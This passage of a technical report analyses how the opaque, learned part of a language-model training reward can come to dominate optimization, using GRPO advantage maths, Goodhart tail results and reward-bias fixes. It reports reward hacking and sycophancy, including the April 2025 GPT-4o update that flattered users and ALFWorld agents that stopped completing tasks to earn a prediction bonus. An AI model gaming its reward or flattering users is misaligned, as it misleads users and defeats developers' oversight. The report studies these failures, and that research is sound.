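Statisticians have built similar two-part models for ordinary tables of data. Sani, Nabi and colleagues (2020), in *A Semiparametric Approach to Interpretable Machine Learning*, add an uninterpretable residual to a readable regression. Wang, Yang and colleagues (2021), in *Partially Interpretable Estimators (PIE)*, train the two parts together: a sum of one curve per feature, and a set of decision trees for interactions between features. They measure interpretability with a ratio called the π-score:

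π-score = R² of the readable part / R² of the whole model

R² is the fraction of the variation in the target that the predictions explain. If the readable part explains 60% and the whole model 75%, the π-score is the ratio of the two, 0.8. A linear regression has a π-score of 1 by definition, however badly it predicts, so an auditor should report both R² values, not just the ratio. If the readable part and the residual cancel each other, as in Hassaballa and Lazar's experiment, the readable part alone may predict worse than a constant, which makes the π-score negative.

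*Preference learning in shades of gray* (2026) applies the same combination to human preferences, adding four readable features to a neural representation of the text: the response's length, signs of refusal, toxicity, and similarity to the prompt. The best version reached an AUC of 0.84, and the features helped far more together than any one of them alone. However, the experiment measures what the features add to a network, while an auditor needs to know what the network adds to the features. These two amounts can differ a lot when the network and the features contain the same information.

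### Coverage

Coverage is the fraction of cases that the explicit term can settle alone. With a verifier, a case is a pair of responses, and the verifier settles it if one response passes and the other fails. If a fraction p of the responses to a prompt pass, two independent draws get different verdicts with probability 2p(1 − p). This is 42% in the four-response example, where p = 0.3, and about 2% on a prompt where 99% of responses pass. It can never exceed 50%, so even an error-free verifier leaves at least half of the pairs to the rest of the reward.

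Graded rules can separate more pairs, but a difference in R_exp settles a pair only if the residual cannot outweigh it. In the example, D's three points from the reward model outweigh B's one point from the verifier. When the terms are added, a cautious auditor counts a pair as settled only if the explicit difference exceeds the residual's full range on that prompt. No pair in the example meets this test, so coverage is zero.

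Ghosh, Yu and colleagues (2023), in *Dividing and Conquering a BlackBox to a Mixture of Interpretable Models*, split a trained image classifier into several readable experts and a residual network. Each expert applies logical rules to concepts, and a selector sends each image either to an expert or to the residual. Across seven combinations of dataset and network, the experts handled 90% to 98% of the test images. That range is partly by design, because Ghosh and colleagues kept adding experts until the experts' coverage reached at least 90% or the residual's accuracy fell below 70%.

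The images left to the residual were the hard ones, which the original network also classified poorly. In one experiment with bird photographs, the experts were 86% accurate on the 90% of images they handled, and overall accuracy with the residual included was 84%. This implies that roughly two thirds of the remaining images were classified correctly. Coverage counts easy and hard cases equally, so 90% coverage can still leave most of the difficult judgments to the residual.

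### Editing the concepts and the residual

Removing a term is simple when the reward is a sum, but if a network combines readable and opaque inputs internally, the auditor has to change one input and see how the output responds. Researchers developed this test for concept bottleneck models. Like the image classifiers of Yuksekgonul and colleagues, these models predict readable concepts first and then the label, often with the help of a residual.

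Laguna, Marcinkevičs and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Concept Bottleneck Models*, give a general measure, which they call intervenability:

intervenability = average of (prediction loss before the edit − prediction loss after the edit)

The edit replaces the predicted concepts with other values, usually the true ones. A large value means that correcting the concepts improves the output.

In *Benchmarking and Enhancing Disentanglement in Concept-Residual Models*, Zabounidis, Oguntola and colleagues (2023) separately inserted the true concepts, inserted the concepts predicted for another random image, and replaced the residual with random values. For CIFAR-100, the concepts were 20 broad categories with five classes in each, so even perfect concepts allow only 20% accuracy without a residual. For the bird photographs, the concepts were enough to identify every species. The table gives accuracy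 for an unrestricted residual and for two ways of separating the residual from the concepts. One penalizes correlation between them, and the other penalizes mutual information, a measure of dependence that is zero only if the two are independent.

| Data and residual | No edit | True concepts | Random concepts | Random residual |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-100, unrestricted | 60% | 72% | 59% | 2% |
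| CIFAR-100, correlation penalty | 60% | 73% | 59% | 2% |
| CIFAR-100, mutual-information penalty | 60% | 83% | 8% | 11% |
| Birds, unrestricted | 79% | 93% | 75% | 4% |
| Birds, correlation penalty | 79% | 94% | 61% | 16% |
| Birds, mutual-information penalty | 76% | 96% | 19% | 44% |

All three CIFAR-100 models were equally accurate before any edit, but they worked very differently. In the unrestricted model, substituting wrong concepts lowered accuracy by one point, while substituting a random residual reduced it to almost nothing. Supplying the true concepts still raised its accuracy by 12 points, so an auditor who tried only that edit would have concluded that the concepts mattered a lot. In the bird data, the residual had nothing to add to the concepts, yet the unrestricted model barely relied on its concepts, so its residual must have duplicated them.

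The correlation penalty made almost no difference on CIFAR-100. Orthogonal projection may have the same problem, because a residual that is uncorrelated with the explicit features can still contain the same information in a nonlinear form. Zabounidis and colleagues also checked which measure of dependence predicted accuracy after they inserted true concepts. For CIFAR-100 models with 8 to 32 residual variables, mutual information explained 79% to 88% of the variation in accuracy, compared with at most 13% for correlation.

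Marcou, Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues (2026), in *Residual Stochastic Concept Bottleneck Models*, let a corrected concept change the residual too. Their model treats the concept scores and the residual variables as jointly normal. If someone changes the concept scores from their predicted means μ_c to z_c, the mean of the residual variables moves from μ_r to

μ_r + Σ_rc Σ_cc⁻¹ (z_c − μ_c)

Here Σ_rc is the matrix of covariances between the residual variables and the concepts, and Σ_cc is the covariance matrix of the concepts. The formula is a regression of the residual on the concepts.

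Marcou and colleagues made the concepts inadequate by cutting a list of 112 bird concepts to 22 and a list of 85 animal concepts to 9. A similar model without a residual was then 49.0% accurate on birds and 68.4% on animals. With 20 residual variables, accuracy was 68.2% on birds and 91.8% on animals. Correcting all the concepts raised the bird model's accuracy to more than 90%, so the concepts still had a strong effect.

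As a stress test on the bird data, they then enlarged the residual to 500 variables. Correcting concepts now barely changed accuracy, unless training had included an extra loss for errors that remain after correction. With that loss, the large model responded to corrections about as well as the small one. Both versions predicted the concepts about equally well, so checking the concept predictions would not have revealed the problem.

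Letting the residual update after a concept is corrected complicates an audit, because the correction then affects the output both directly and through the residual. Repeating the correction with the residual held fixed would separate the two effects.

When a reward model combines rule scores and a text representation in one network, an auditor can swap the rule scores of two responses to the same prompt, then swap their text representations, and compare how often each swap changes the ranking. When the reward is a plain sum, swapping adds little information. Replacing R_res with the residual score of another random response produces a mean squared change in the total of 2 × Var(R_res), and the auditor already knows that variance.

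### A perfect score by construction

Madsen, Ismail and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models*, built a language model, Steerling-8B, with a concept layer just before the output. The layer splits the model's internal state into known concepts, which have labels; unknown concepts, which the model learned without labels; and a residual. The score of each possible next token is then exactly k + u + e, the sum of the contributions from the three parts. Madsen and colleagues define

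concept contribution = (|k| + |u|) / (|k| + |u| + |e|)

and average it over many predictions. For Steerling-8B, it was 85.1% after the main training run and 87.6% after a shorter follow-up run.

The concept contribution is not the readable share, because the formula counts both the model's 33,732 known concepts and its 101,196 unknown ones. In a reward, the unknown concepts' term, u, would belong to the residual. The formula also uses absolute values, which hide cancellation. If k = 5, u = −5 and e = 1, the concept contribution is 91%, although k and u cancel and the token's score equals e.

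Madsen and colleagues kept the residual after comparing training with and without it on a smaller model. Without it, concept contribution was 100%, but prediction error was higher from the start. Accuracy on HellaSwag, a test of choosing the sensible ending to a short passage, leveled off at about 0.31 instead of 0.36. Guessing among the four endings gives 0.25, so the model lost nearly half of its advantage over chance.

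The perfect score proves little because it follows from the formula. When e = 0, the numerator and denominator are equal, so even a model with random weights would score 100%. The information that the residual used to carry can move into the unknown concepts. The score also depends on how those concepts are represented. In another of their comparisons, compressing the unknown concepts' representations to save memory lowered concept contribution from about 0.90 to 0.80, while the known concepts matched their labels just as well as before.

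A reward designer can likewise get a residual share of zero by deleting the reward model. The informative number is then the accuracy loss.

### Leakage

The explicit term can also contain opaque content through leakage, which occurs when a readable component carries information that its label does not describe. In the citation example, suppose a neural grader scores responses for citing sources but also gives some credit for thoroughness, so its score is s = φ + 0.5ψ. If the designer sets R_exp = s and uses no reward model, the total reward is unchanged, but the residual's share falls from 32% to zero.

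A comparison by Marcou and colleagues shows a clear case of leakage. Concept embedding models have no separate residual, but they represent each concept with a list of numbers instead of a yes or no. With only the nine animal concepts, such a model was 91.9% accurate, while a linear classifier given the true yes-or-no values reached only 76.2%. The embedding model's last step is also linear, so much of its accuracy must come from information beyond the nine labels.

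Ordinary training encourages leakage because extra information in a concept score improves the final prediction. To counter this, Madsen and colleagues randomly replace some predicted concepts with the labeled ones during training. In one test, they let the replacement rate fall to zero instead of stopping at one half. The model predicted text just as well, but a language model rated how well the concepts matched their labels at about 2.6 out of 5 instead of 3.7.

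Rubrics for language-model rewards can have the same problem when a neural judge fills them in. *Rubric Semantics or Numerical Priors?* (2026) tested judges by reversing the numbers of a rubric's levels while keeping each level's description. If only the descriptions mattered, converting the scores back to the original scale would make them agree with the first run as well as an ordinary repeat does. Across 35 combinations of judge and benchmark, agreement was never better than in an ordinary repeat. The reversal affected every judge to some extent, though the size of the drop varied widely. Some of what such a rubric contributes to a reward therefore comes from how its levels are numbered.

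To test for leakage, an auditor can measure the named quality independently on a sample of responses, using a program if one exists and human labelers otherwise. The auditor then replaces the grader's scores with these measurements and moves the difference into the residual. For the citation grader, the auditor checks the citations themselves. The difference s − φ is 0.5ψ, and the residual's share is 32% again.

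## Why a small share can come to govern the optimized policy

In the four-response example, the residual accounts for 3.7% of the variance in reward under the reference policy, before training. The table applies the formula for π* to the same four responses at decreasing values of β, which let the policy move further from the reference. The last column gives the residual's share of the variance on each new policy's own responses.

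| Policy | A and C | B | D | Residual's variance share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference | 70% | 30% | 0.1% | 3.7% |
| β = 1 | 46% | 53% | 1.3% | 29% |
| β = 0.5 | 21% | 67% | 12% | 103% |
| β = 0.3 | 2% | 27% | 71% | 141% |

D starts out 300 times rarer than B but scores 2 points more. Training multiplies the odds of D against B by exp(2/β), which is about 7 at β = 1, 55 at β = 0.5 and 786 at β = 0.3. D becomes more likely than B when β falls below about 0.35.

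Rarity does little to keep a response from dominating the optimized policy, because its effect is only logarithmic. A response that is k times rarer than another becomes equally likely under the optimized policy if it scores β · log k more points. At β = 0.3, D must score 1.7 points more than B, and it scores 2 more. A response a million times rarer than B would need a lead of only 4.1 points.

The verifier's pass rate, which is B's probability, climbs from 30% to 67% and then drops to 27%. A developer who watched only the pass rate would have been pleased with the run at β = 0.5, when D already had 12% of the probability.

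The variance share is exactly the fraction of the next small gain in reward that comes from the residual. Differentiating the formula for π* shows that as 1/β increases, the average residual score rises at the rate Cov(R_res, R_tot) and the average total at the rate Var(R_tot), both taken over the current policy's responses. The share is 3.7% at the start of training. At β = 0.5, it exceeds 100% because lowering β further raises the residual's average and lowers the pass rate.

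### Thin and thick tails

How much a small residual can come to govern the policy under a real reward depends partly on how extreme the residual can get. Suppose first that the two terms are independent and that each follows a normal distribution over the reference policy's responses. Training then raises the average of each term by its variance divided by β, so a residual with 4% of the variance supplies 4% of the gain at every β. Selecting high-scoring responses gives the same split. If a response's total is t points above average, the residual supplies 4% of those points on average. An auditor of such a reward would therefore need to measure the share only once.

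Suppose the residual's share stays at 4% but its tail is thicker. Let R_exp be normal with variance 1, and let R_res follow a Student t-distribution with 3 degrees of freedom, scaled to a variance of 0.042. Most residual scores are tiny, but the chance of a score above t shrinks only as 1/t³. The explicit term exceeds 3 points about twenty times as often as the residual does. The two exceed 4 points about equally often, and the residual exceeds 5 points fifty times as often as the explicit term does. As selection goes from mild to severe, the selected responses shift from mostly those that do well on the explicit term to mostly those with extreme residuals.

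*Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024), named after Goodhart's law, the adage that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target, analyzes reward model error in training with a KL penalty. It writes the reward as U = V + X, where V is a response's true utility and X is the reward model's error. A distribution is heavy-tailed if the chance of exceeding x eventually shrinks more slowly than any exponential e^(−ax) with a > 0. The paper proves that if the reward is heavy-tailed under the reference policy, policies exist with arbitrarily high average reward and arbitrarily small KL divergence from the reference policy. When the heavy tail comes from the error and the utility is light-tailed, such a policy can be no more useful than the reference policy.

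The proof is a recipe. Pick a high threshold t and make responses that score above it appear with probability c/t. The average reward rises by at least about c, and the KL divergence is at most about

(c/t) · log( c / (t · P(U > t)) )

If the tail is P(U > t) = 1/t³ and c = 10, then at t = 1,000 one response in 100 is extreme and the divergence is about 0.16. At t = 1,000,000, one response in 100,000 is extreme and the divergence is about 0.0003, but the gain in average reward is still at least about 10. With an exponential tail, the logarithm would grow in proportion to t, so the divergence would stay near c no matter how high the threshold was.

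Kwa and colleagues also studied simple selection, which keeps only the responses whose total exceeds a threshold. Those results hold for any two independent quantities that meet conditions on their tails, so R_exp can take the place of V and R_res the place of X. A verifier makes the reason easy to see. If a fraction p of responses pass and the residual is independent of the verdict, the odds of a pass among responses with a total above t are

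p/(1 − p) × P(R_res > t − 1) / P(R_res > t)

For a normal residual, the ratio on the right grows without limit as t rises, so nearly all the selected responses pass. For the usual heavy-tailed residuals, the ratio approaches 1 and the pass rate returns to p, so the verifier's point no longer affects which responses are selected, even though it is still part of the reward.

A real reward model can't strictly have such tails, because a finite context window allows only finitely many inputs and one of them must have the highest score. What matters is the shape of the tail over the range that training can reach, which has to be measured. Kwa and colleagues had the language model Llama 7B-chat write 16,000 short texts and scored them with Starling 7B-alpha, an open reward model. The scores looked roughly normal, but those for random strings of tokens were harder to classify.

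They then searched directly for token sequences with high rewards. The best scored 2.24, against an average of 0.33, but was so improbable that using it 1% of the time would produce a KL divergence of 13.35 and raise the average reward by only about 0.02. This is decent evidence that one reward model of that period had a thin tail, although a better search might have found sequences with higher rewards. An auditor can examine a residual's tail by plotting its highest scores on the sampled responses.

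### High residuals with low explicit scores

A thin tail is reassuring only if the terms are independent. Kwa and colleagues give a counterexample in which utility V is normal with variance 1. The error X is normal with variance 4 when V lies between −1 and 1, and zero otherwise. The error averages zero at every level of utility, and no tail is heavy. But only mediocre responses can have large errors, so a high threshold selects them. The limit of the average utility should be 1, not 0 as they state, because selection still favors the top of the interval. With either limit, utility stops rising however strong the selection.

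Dependence between error and utility may also explain why optimizing hard against small reward models eventually makes responses worse, as Gao, Schulman and Hilton found in 2023. Independent, light-tailed errors would not have this effect. Since the open reward models looked light-tailed, Kwa and colleagues suspect that the errors depend on utility, though they note that the OpenAI reward models that Gao and colleagues used may have had heavier tails.

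*On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (El-Mhamdi and Hoang, 2024) distinguishes a weak form of the law, in which optimizing the measure too far is useless for the true goal, from a strong form, in which it is harmful. The paper proves that which form applies depends on the tail of the distribution of the discrepancy between goal and measure.

*The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law* (2025) drops the assumption that the goal and the discrepancy are independent. In one of its cases, the goal has an exponential tail, the discrepancy has a tail of 1/x^b, and large discrepancies occur mainly where the goal is low. Optimization then drives the goal toward zero. The goal falls faster when b is larger, which makes the discrepancy's tail thinner, so a tail plot alone would mislead an auditor in this case.

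D shows the same coupling on a small scale. It has a high residual but fails the verifier, so strong optimization lowered the pass rate to 27%. If the residual had been independent of the verdict, the pass rate would have stayed at 30% or above. An auditor should therefore look up the explicit scores of the responses with the highest residuals.

### Linear reliance

Dependence between features also affects what happens when a developer adds an explicit term to cancel a known bias in a learned reward, for instance a penalty on length. Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Bias Substitution*, argue that such a fix can move the optimization onto another bias that correlates with the first. They list features φ₁, …, φ_K of a response, such as its length or how confident it sounds, and define the linear reliance of a reward R̃ on them as

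g = (E[ΦΦᵀ])⁻¹ E[ΦR̃]

Here Φ is the column of feature values and E is the average over the audit distribution. This is the regression behind orthogonal projection, applied here to the whole reward. Its coefficients split the reward into

R̃ = g₁φ₁ + … + g_Kφ_K + R̃_⊥

where the remainder R̃_⊥ is orthogonal to every feature on the audit distribution. In the citation example, if both qualities average zero, the reliance on citations is 1.4 when citations are the only listed feature and 1 when thoroughness is on the list too.

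The standard fix for feature i subtracts g_iφ_i from the reward. On the audit distribution, this reduces the reward's reliance on that feature to exactly zero and leaves the other coefficients unchanged. A check for the targeted bias on that distribution passes automatically, so it gives no evidence about the policy that training will produce.

Lamparth and colleagues classify the effect of a fix by comparing the best policy under the original reward with the best policy under the corrected one. They check whether the average true reward rises and whether the average of any other spurious feature changes. A feature is spurious if the true reward doesn't depend on it once the prompt and the other features are known.

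| True reward | Other spurious features unchanged | Some other spurious feature changes |
|---|---|---|
| Rises | Successful mitigation | Contaminated success |
| Unchanged | Silent non-op | Neutral bias substitution |
| Falls | Overcorrection | Harmful bias substitution |

A further category, audit-distribution sensitivity, covers fixes whose cell in this table depends on the data used to estimate g. For example, a length correction fitted to human judgments may fall in a different cell from one fitted to a language model's judgments.

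### What no score on the audit distribution can detect

Lamparth and colleagues prove that no score computed on the audit distribution can always distinguish a successful fix from a contaminated success, a harmful substitution or an overcorrection. Such scores include ranking accuracy, win rates, calibration and linear reliance itself, and the result holds even if the score uses the true reward.

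The proof needs only three features, which one can think of as length, confidence and quality. The true reward is quality, the learned reward is length + confidence + quality, and the fix removes length. On the audit distribution the three features are independent standard normals. The reference policy also produces normally distributed features with variance 1, but in its responses length may correlate with the other two. Rewarding length then also raises whatever correlates positively with length, and removing the reward for length takes that side effect away. If length has a correlation of ρ with another feature, the fix changes that feature's average by −ρ/β. At β = 1, four reference policies give four outcomes:

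| Correlation of length with confidence | Correlation of length with quality | Change in confidence | Change in true reward | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −0.5 | 0 | +0.5 | Successful mitigation |
| 0.5 | −0.5 | −0.5 | +0.5 | Contaminated success |
| 0.5 | 0.1 | −0.5 | −0.1 | Harmful substitution |
| 0 | 0.5 | 0 | −0.5 | Overcorrection |

All four rows have the same learned reward, corrected reward, true reward and audit distribution, so every score computed from these is the same.

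In the row for harmful substitution, the fall in confidence counts as a displaced bias because the definition includes any change in another spurious feature, though few people would call it that. With a correlation of −0.5, confidence would rise instead, and the proof would still hold.

The theorem assumes that training reaches the exact optimum π*, that rewards and features are bounded on the reference policy's responses (the proof cuts off the normal distributions far from zero), and that no listed feature duplicates the others. It also assumes that each feature can vary while the rest stay fixed. Lamparth and colleagues admit that this last assumption is fragile for text, since a very short response can't contain many exclamation marks.

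For an audit, it matters more that all four reference policies differ from the audit distribution. If the audit responses come from the reference policy and β is known, the auditor can weight each response by exp(R_tot/β), rescale within each prompt, and estimate the optimized policy's averages without training anything. The remaining difficulty is sampling error, as it was for the variance share. In the four-response example with β = 0.3, D's true probability under the optimized policy is 71%. With 500 sampled responses, the most likely outcome is that D never appears and the estimate is 0%, while if D appears once, the estimate is about 83%.

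Audit scores still have some value despite the theorem. Lamparth and colleagues cite an experiment in which Wen and colleagues trained ten reward models with varying amounts of label noise and optimized a policy against each. The models' accuracy on a standard benchmark had a rank correlation with the quality of the outcome of 0.75 when the policy picked the best of several responses, and 0.61 under reinforcement learning. Accuracy on a fixed set is a fair guide to which reward model is better on average, but it can't show that a particular fix works.

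A second theorem shows that the outcome can be identified from the averages of the true reward and of every listed spurious feature, taken over the responses of the policies before and after the fix. This result follows almost directly from the definitions, and using it requires a measure of true reward and a complete list of spurious features, which nobody has. In practice, it can at most support the claim that no substitution occurred among the measured features.

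Lamparth and colleagues recommend a short training run with the corrected reward, or a best-of-N test, which selects the highest-reward response from N samples. Developers should run either test with at least two reference policies of different origin and report changes in length, confidence and sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear) alongside correctness. They should also report the standard deviation of the reward before and after the fix, since shrinking the reward has the same effect as raising β. If the true reward falls, repeating the test with only part of the correction shows whether the fix was too strong or removed something useful.

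### A length penalty that reduced accuracy

Lamparth and colleagues ran the experiment on a reward with exactly the form R_exp + R_res. The learned term was the score of Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B, an open reward model, and the explicit term was a length penalty:

R_tot = R_RM − λ · (number of tokens)/100

They trained Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, a small language model, with GRPO for 600 steps at β = 0.02, using four random seeds for each λ value (0, 4 and 8). They tested the models on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam, and on TriviaQA, a set of factual questions with free-form answers, where each model also stated how confident it was. Here, AUROC measures how well that confidence separates right answers from wrong ones; 0.5 is chance.

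| Measure | Before training | λ = 0 | λ = 4 | λ = 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Response length in tokens | 192 | 204 | 188 | 170 |
| MMLU accuracy | 0.60 | 0.61 | 0.61 | 0.62 |
| TriviaQA accuracy | 0.56 | 0.56 | 0.52 | 0.41 |
| Stated confidence | 0.81 | 0.80 | 0.82 | 0.84 |
| AUROC of confidence | 0.71 | 0.72 | 0.71 | 0.65 |

The penalty shortened the responses as intended. At λ = 8, accuracy also fell sharply and stated confidence rose slightly. Training without the penalty changed neither, so the penalty must have caused both changes. Sycophancy did not change significantly.

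The drop in accuracy is large but imprecise, with a 95% interval of 0.29 to 0.52 at λ = 8, and at λ = 4 most of the changes are within the noise. The explanation is less certain than the result. Lamparth and colleagues argue that reward models favor confident answers and that a length penalty removes hedging, but they didn't test whether the reward model's scores depended more on confidence after the penalty, so the penalty could have reduced accuracy in some other way. They also tested only one policy, one reward model and one set of training prompts. Still, this is direct evidence that a readable one-line term meant to correct one bias can change behavior that the term doesn't cover.

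A second experiment tested two published corrections for length bias on five reward models, each of which chose the best of 64 responses per prompt. One correction subtracts a smooth curve fitted to reward against length. On AlpacaEval, a set of general instructions, it cut the average absolute correlation between reward and length from 0.316 to 0.037 when responses to all prompts were pooled. But the models choose among responses to the same prompt, and within prompts the average rose from 0.103 to 0.116. With this correction, one reward model's choices on grade-school mathematics problems fell from 71.5% correct to 67.9%. The other correction, which removes a length-related direction from the reward model's internal representation, brought the within-prompt correlation closer to zero for all five models on AlpacaEval and improved the chosen responses for four of them. Some corrections therefore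 do carry over to the selected responses, but the pooled correlation did not help identify which.

Lamparth and colleagues reviewed 30 published works on reducing bias in preference learning and found that none provided the evidence required by the reviewers' second theorem. In five, the true reward fell in at least one setting, including two failures found only in the reviewers' own retests. Twelve others reported an improvement in the trained policy but did not track a stated list of other biases. The remaining thirteen did not measure the policy's true reward. The reviewers set this standard themselves and it is demanding, so a method that misses it may still work.

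### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

OpenAI has described something similar in a deployed product, ChatGPT. On April 25, 2025, it finished releasing an update to GPT-4o, then one of ChatGPT's main models, that made the model noticeably more sycophantic. The model flattered users, validated their doubts and encouraged impulsive actions. OpenAI began to withdraw the update three days later. The forum post *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025) quotes the company's first explanation, which was that it had focused too much on short-term feedback.

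OpenAI published a fuller account, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), on May 2. OpenAI says it trains its models on several reward signals at once and that their relative weights shape the result. The update added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings of responses. It also changed how the model used memory and fresher data. Each change had looked beneficial by itself, but OpenAI believes that together they "weakened the influence of our primary reward signal", which had been keeping sycophancy in check.

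OpenAI's evaluations before release missed the problem. Its tests on fixed datasets generally looked good, and none of the tests used to decide on release measured sycophancy. Some expert testers said that the model felt slightly off, but the company released it because the users who tried it seemed to like it. That user trial examined the optimized policy's own responses, as Lamparth and colleagues recommend. But one of its measures was the same thumbs-up and thumbs-down feedback that the new signal rewarded, so it was poorly suited to revealing a bias in that feedback. Checking the trained policy for such a bias requires a measure that isn't also part of the reward.

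The case is limited evidence about residuals. OpenAI doesn't disclose whether the primary signal consisted of readable rules or was itself a learned model, so the episode may have involved two opaque terms. It also doesn't disclose the signals' weights or their shares of the reward, so the new signal's share may have been small or large. It reports no measurement of how much sycophancy increased and no comparison with a model trained without the thumbs signal, and it describes its explanation as an early assessment.

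## Measuring the residual's share of the training signal

OpenAI did not disclose how much each reward signal contributed to the GPT-4o update, but any developer can record this during training. The training algorithm converts each response's total reward into an advantage, which splits into an explicit part and a residual part. The size of each part depends on both the reward and the algorithm.

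### Splitting the advantage in GRPO

Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), which Shao and colleagues introduced in 2024, works on a group of responses to one prompt, often between 4 and 16. As a formula, the advantage of response j is

A_j = (R_tot,j − m) / σ

where m is the mean and σ the standard deviation of the group's total rewards. Training then makes responses with positive advantages more likely and those with negative advantages less likely, in proportion to the size of the advantage. A clipping rule limits how much any token's probability can gain from one batch. The group mean replaces the separate value network that older algorithms train as a baseline.

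When the total is a plain sum, so is the advantage. The residual's part is

A_res,j = (R_res,j − m_res) / σ

where m_res is the residual's mean in the group, and the explicit part has the same form. The advantages in a group have a variance of 1, so the residual's share of that variance is

advantage share = Cov(A_res, A) = [Var(R_res) + Cov(R_exp, R_res)] / σ²

The advantage share is the variance share computed on one group of the policy's own responses. *MO-GRPO* (Ichihara, Jinnai and colleagues, 2025) derives a related quantity, the correlation between each reward and the advantage. Multiplying a term's correlation by the ratio of its standard deviation to σ gives its advantage share.

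### Two groups of eight responses

Suppose a verifier gives 0 or 1 and a reward model adds or subtracts 0.05, similar to the hybrid reward of Tao and colleagues. The following calculation is original to this report and doesn't come from a training run.

In the first group of eight, four responses pass, and the residual is positive for half of the passing responses and half of the failing ones. The verifier's variance is 0.25, the residual's is 0.0025, and their covariance is zero, so the residual's share is 0.0025/0.2525, or about 1%. Passing responses have advantages of 1.09 or 0.90, depending on the residual, and failing ones have −0.90 or −1.09.

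In the second group, all eight responses pass. The verifier's term is constant, so subtracting the mean removes it. The standard deviation falls to 0.05, and dividing by it turns ±0.05 into ±1. The residual supplies 100% of the signal, which is as strong as in the first group. A residual of ±0.0005 would give practically the same advantages, so reducing the reward model's weight does not help.

If 70% of the groups in a batch are uniform (all pass or all fail) and the rest are half correct, the residual's average share is 0.7 × 100% + 0.3 × 1%, or about 70%. Without the division by σ, advantages in the uniform groups would stay at ±0.05. The variance pooled over the batch would then be 0.0025 from the residual and 0.3 × 0.25 = 0.075 from the verifier, so the residual's pooled share would be about 3%.

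Successful training makes uniform groups more common. As the pass rate rises from 50% to 96%, the proportion of groups of eight that are uniform rises from less than 1% to about 72%. The residual's average share of the training signal would therefore rise from about 2% to more than 70% over such a run, with no change to the reward.

Some developers discard uniform groups. *GD²PO* (2026) explains that DAPO, an extension of GRPO, keeps only prompts with mixed verification outcomes. In the example, this filter would reduce the residual's share to 1%. But a filter that checks whether the total rewards are equal would discard nothing, because the residual makes them differ.

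### Small rewards that took over

The closest real case is a set of experiments in *The Dark Room in the Reward Channel* (Wang, 2026). Language models acted as agents in ALFWorld, a text simulation of household tasks, and earned 10 points for completing a task. At each step they also predicted features of the next observation, and a rule scored the prediction. They received the change in that score, multiplied by 0.1, as an extra reward. Because this extra term was readable, the experiments show how GRPO enlarges a small term but provide no evidence specific to learned terms.

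When every attempt at a task failed, the attempts differed almost only in the small term, which the division by σ enlarged. The agents learned to stay where nothing surprising happened. Their predictions became perfect, but their success rate fell to zero. The table gives the average success rate of a 4-billion-parameter model over its last six checks.

| Training setup | Success rate |
|---|---|
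| No prediction reward, with division by σ | 49.5% |
| Prediction reward, with division by σ | 1.0% |
| Prediction reward, all-fail groups dropped | 39.6% |
| Prediction reward, no division by σ | 51.6% |
| No prediction reward, no division by σ | 52.6% |

Most of these figures come from single runs, but the collapse recurred in eleven runs across model sizes and group sizes. Lowering the coefficient from 0.1 to 0.01 did not prevent it. The largest advantages stayed at about 7, which is possible because this implementation standardizes over up to 200 individual steps at once.

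Experiments with learned rewards support the same conclusion, though the effects are milder. *Jointly Reinforcing Diversity and Quality in Language Model Generations* (2025) treats a reward model's score as true quality plus noise. When the responses in a group are about equally good, the division mostly amplifies noise. Removing the division improved both the quality and the diversity of the responses. *Prompt-Level Reward Specifications for Open-Ended Post-Training* (2026) drops the division from a hybrid reward because it gives a group with rewards of 0.45, 0.5 and 0.55 similar advantages to a group with rewards of 0, 0.5 and 1.

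Dropping the division can harm training. In *GDPO*, Liu, Dong and colleagues (2026) trained a small model to call software tools, with one reward for correct calls and another for correct format. The model reached 76% correct format with ordinary GRPO and 0% without the division. One possible reason is that the format reward had a much narrower range and needed the division to enlarge it.

### Normalizing each reward separately

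Liu and colleagues were trying to solve a different problem, the loss of information when GRPO adds rewards before standardizing them. With two pass-or-fail rewards and two responses, totals of 0 and 1 give the same advantages as totals of 0 and 2, although the second pair differs on both rewards. Their method, GDPO, standardizes each reward within the group first and then adds the results:

A_j = w_exp · (R_exp,j − m_exp)/σ_exp + w_res · (R_res,j − m_res)/σ_res

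Here w_exp and w_res are weights the developer chooses, and σ_exp and σ_res are the standard deviations of the two terms within the group. A final step standardizes the sums over the whole batch. This rescales every advantage by the same factor, so the shares don't change.

On the tool-calling task, GDPO achieved an average accuracy of 32.8% and produced the correct format 80.7% of the time, compared with 30.2% and 76.3% for GRPO. Liu and colleagues also trained a 1.5-billion-parameter reasoning model on mathematics, with rewards for correctness and for staying under 4,000 tokens. On AIME, a competition exam, GRPO reduced accuracy from 29.8% to 23.1%, while GDPO kept it at 29.4%. With GDPO, 6.5% of responses exceeded the length limit, compared with 10.8% with GRPO.

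The earlier method of Ichihara and colleagues also standardizes each reward separately. They tested it on translation into Japanese, using BLEURT, a learned score for accuracy, and a readability score as rewards. Under GRPO, a Llama model's readability score rose from 0.67 to 0.90 while its BLEURT score fell from 0.65 to 0.60, so the learned reward was the one that needed protection. In one example, the model answered in English. An outside judge preferred its translations to the original model's only 35.6% of the time, compared with 68.8% with separate normalization.

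The rewards in these experiments were all supposed to matter. A residual that a designer deliberately kept small is different, because normalizing each reward separately removes the difference in size. In the half-correct group, the verifier and the residual each end up with a variance of 1, so with equal weights the residual's share rises from 1% to 50%. Ichihara and colleagues prove that rescaling a reward doesn't change how their method ranks responses, and they count this as an advantage because it saves tuning. But it also means a designer can't limit the residual by scaling it down.

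Applying the limit after normalization, as a weight, fixes this. With w_exp = 1 and w_res = 0.1, the residual's share in the half-correct group is 1% again, and its advantages in a uniform group are ±0.1 before the batch step. Wang similarly capped the separately normalized prediction reward. The agents no longer collapsed, but they completed only 31.2% of tasks, so even a capped term hurt performance considerably.

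*Learn What's Left, Not What's Mastered* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) points out that separate normalization also keeps a reward influential after the policy has nearly mastered it. If one response in a group of eight fails, its advantage on that reward is −2.6, however rare such failures have become across the batch. The paper multiplies each reward's weight by a power of the fraction of its range that the policy has not yet earned. Using this method with a reward model would first require deciding the model's highest attainable score.

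### Normalizing by correlations

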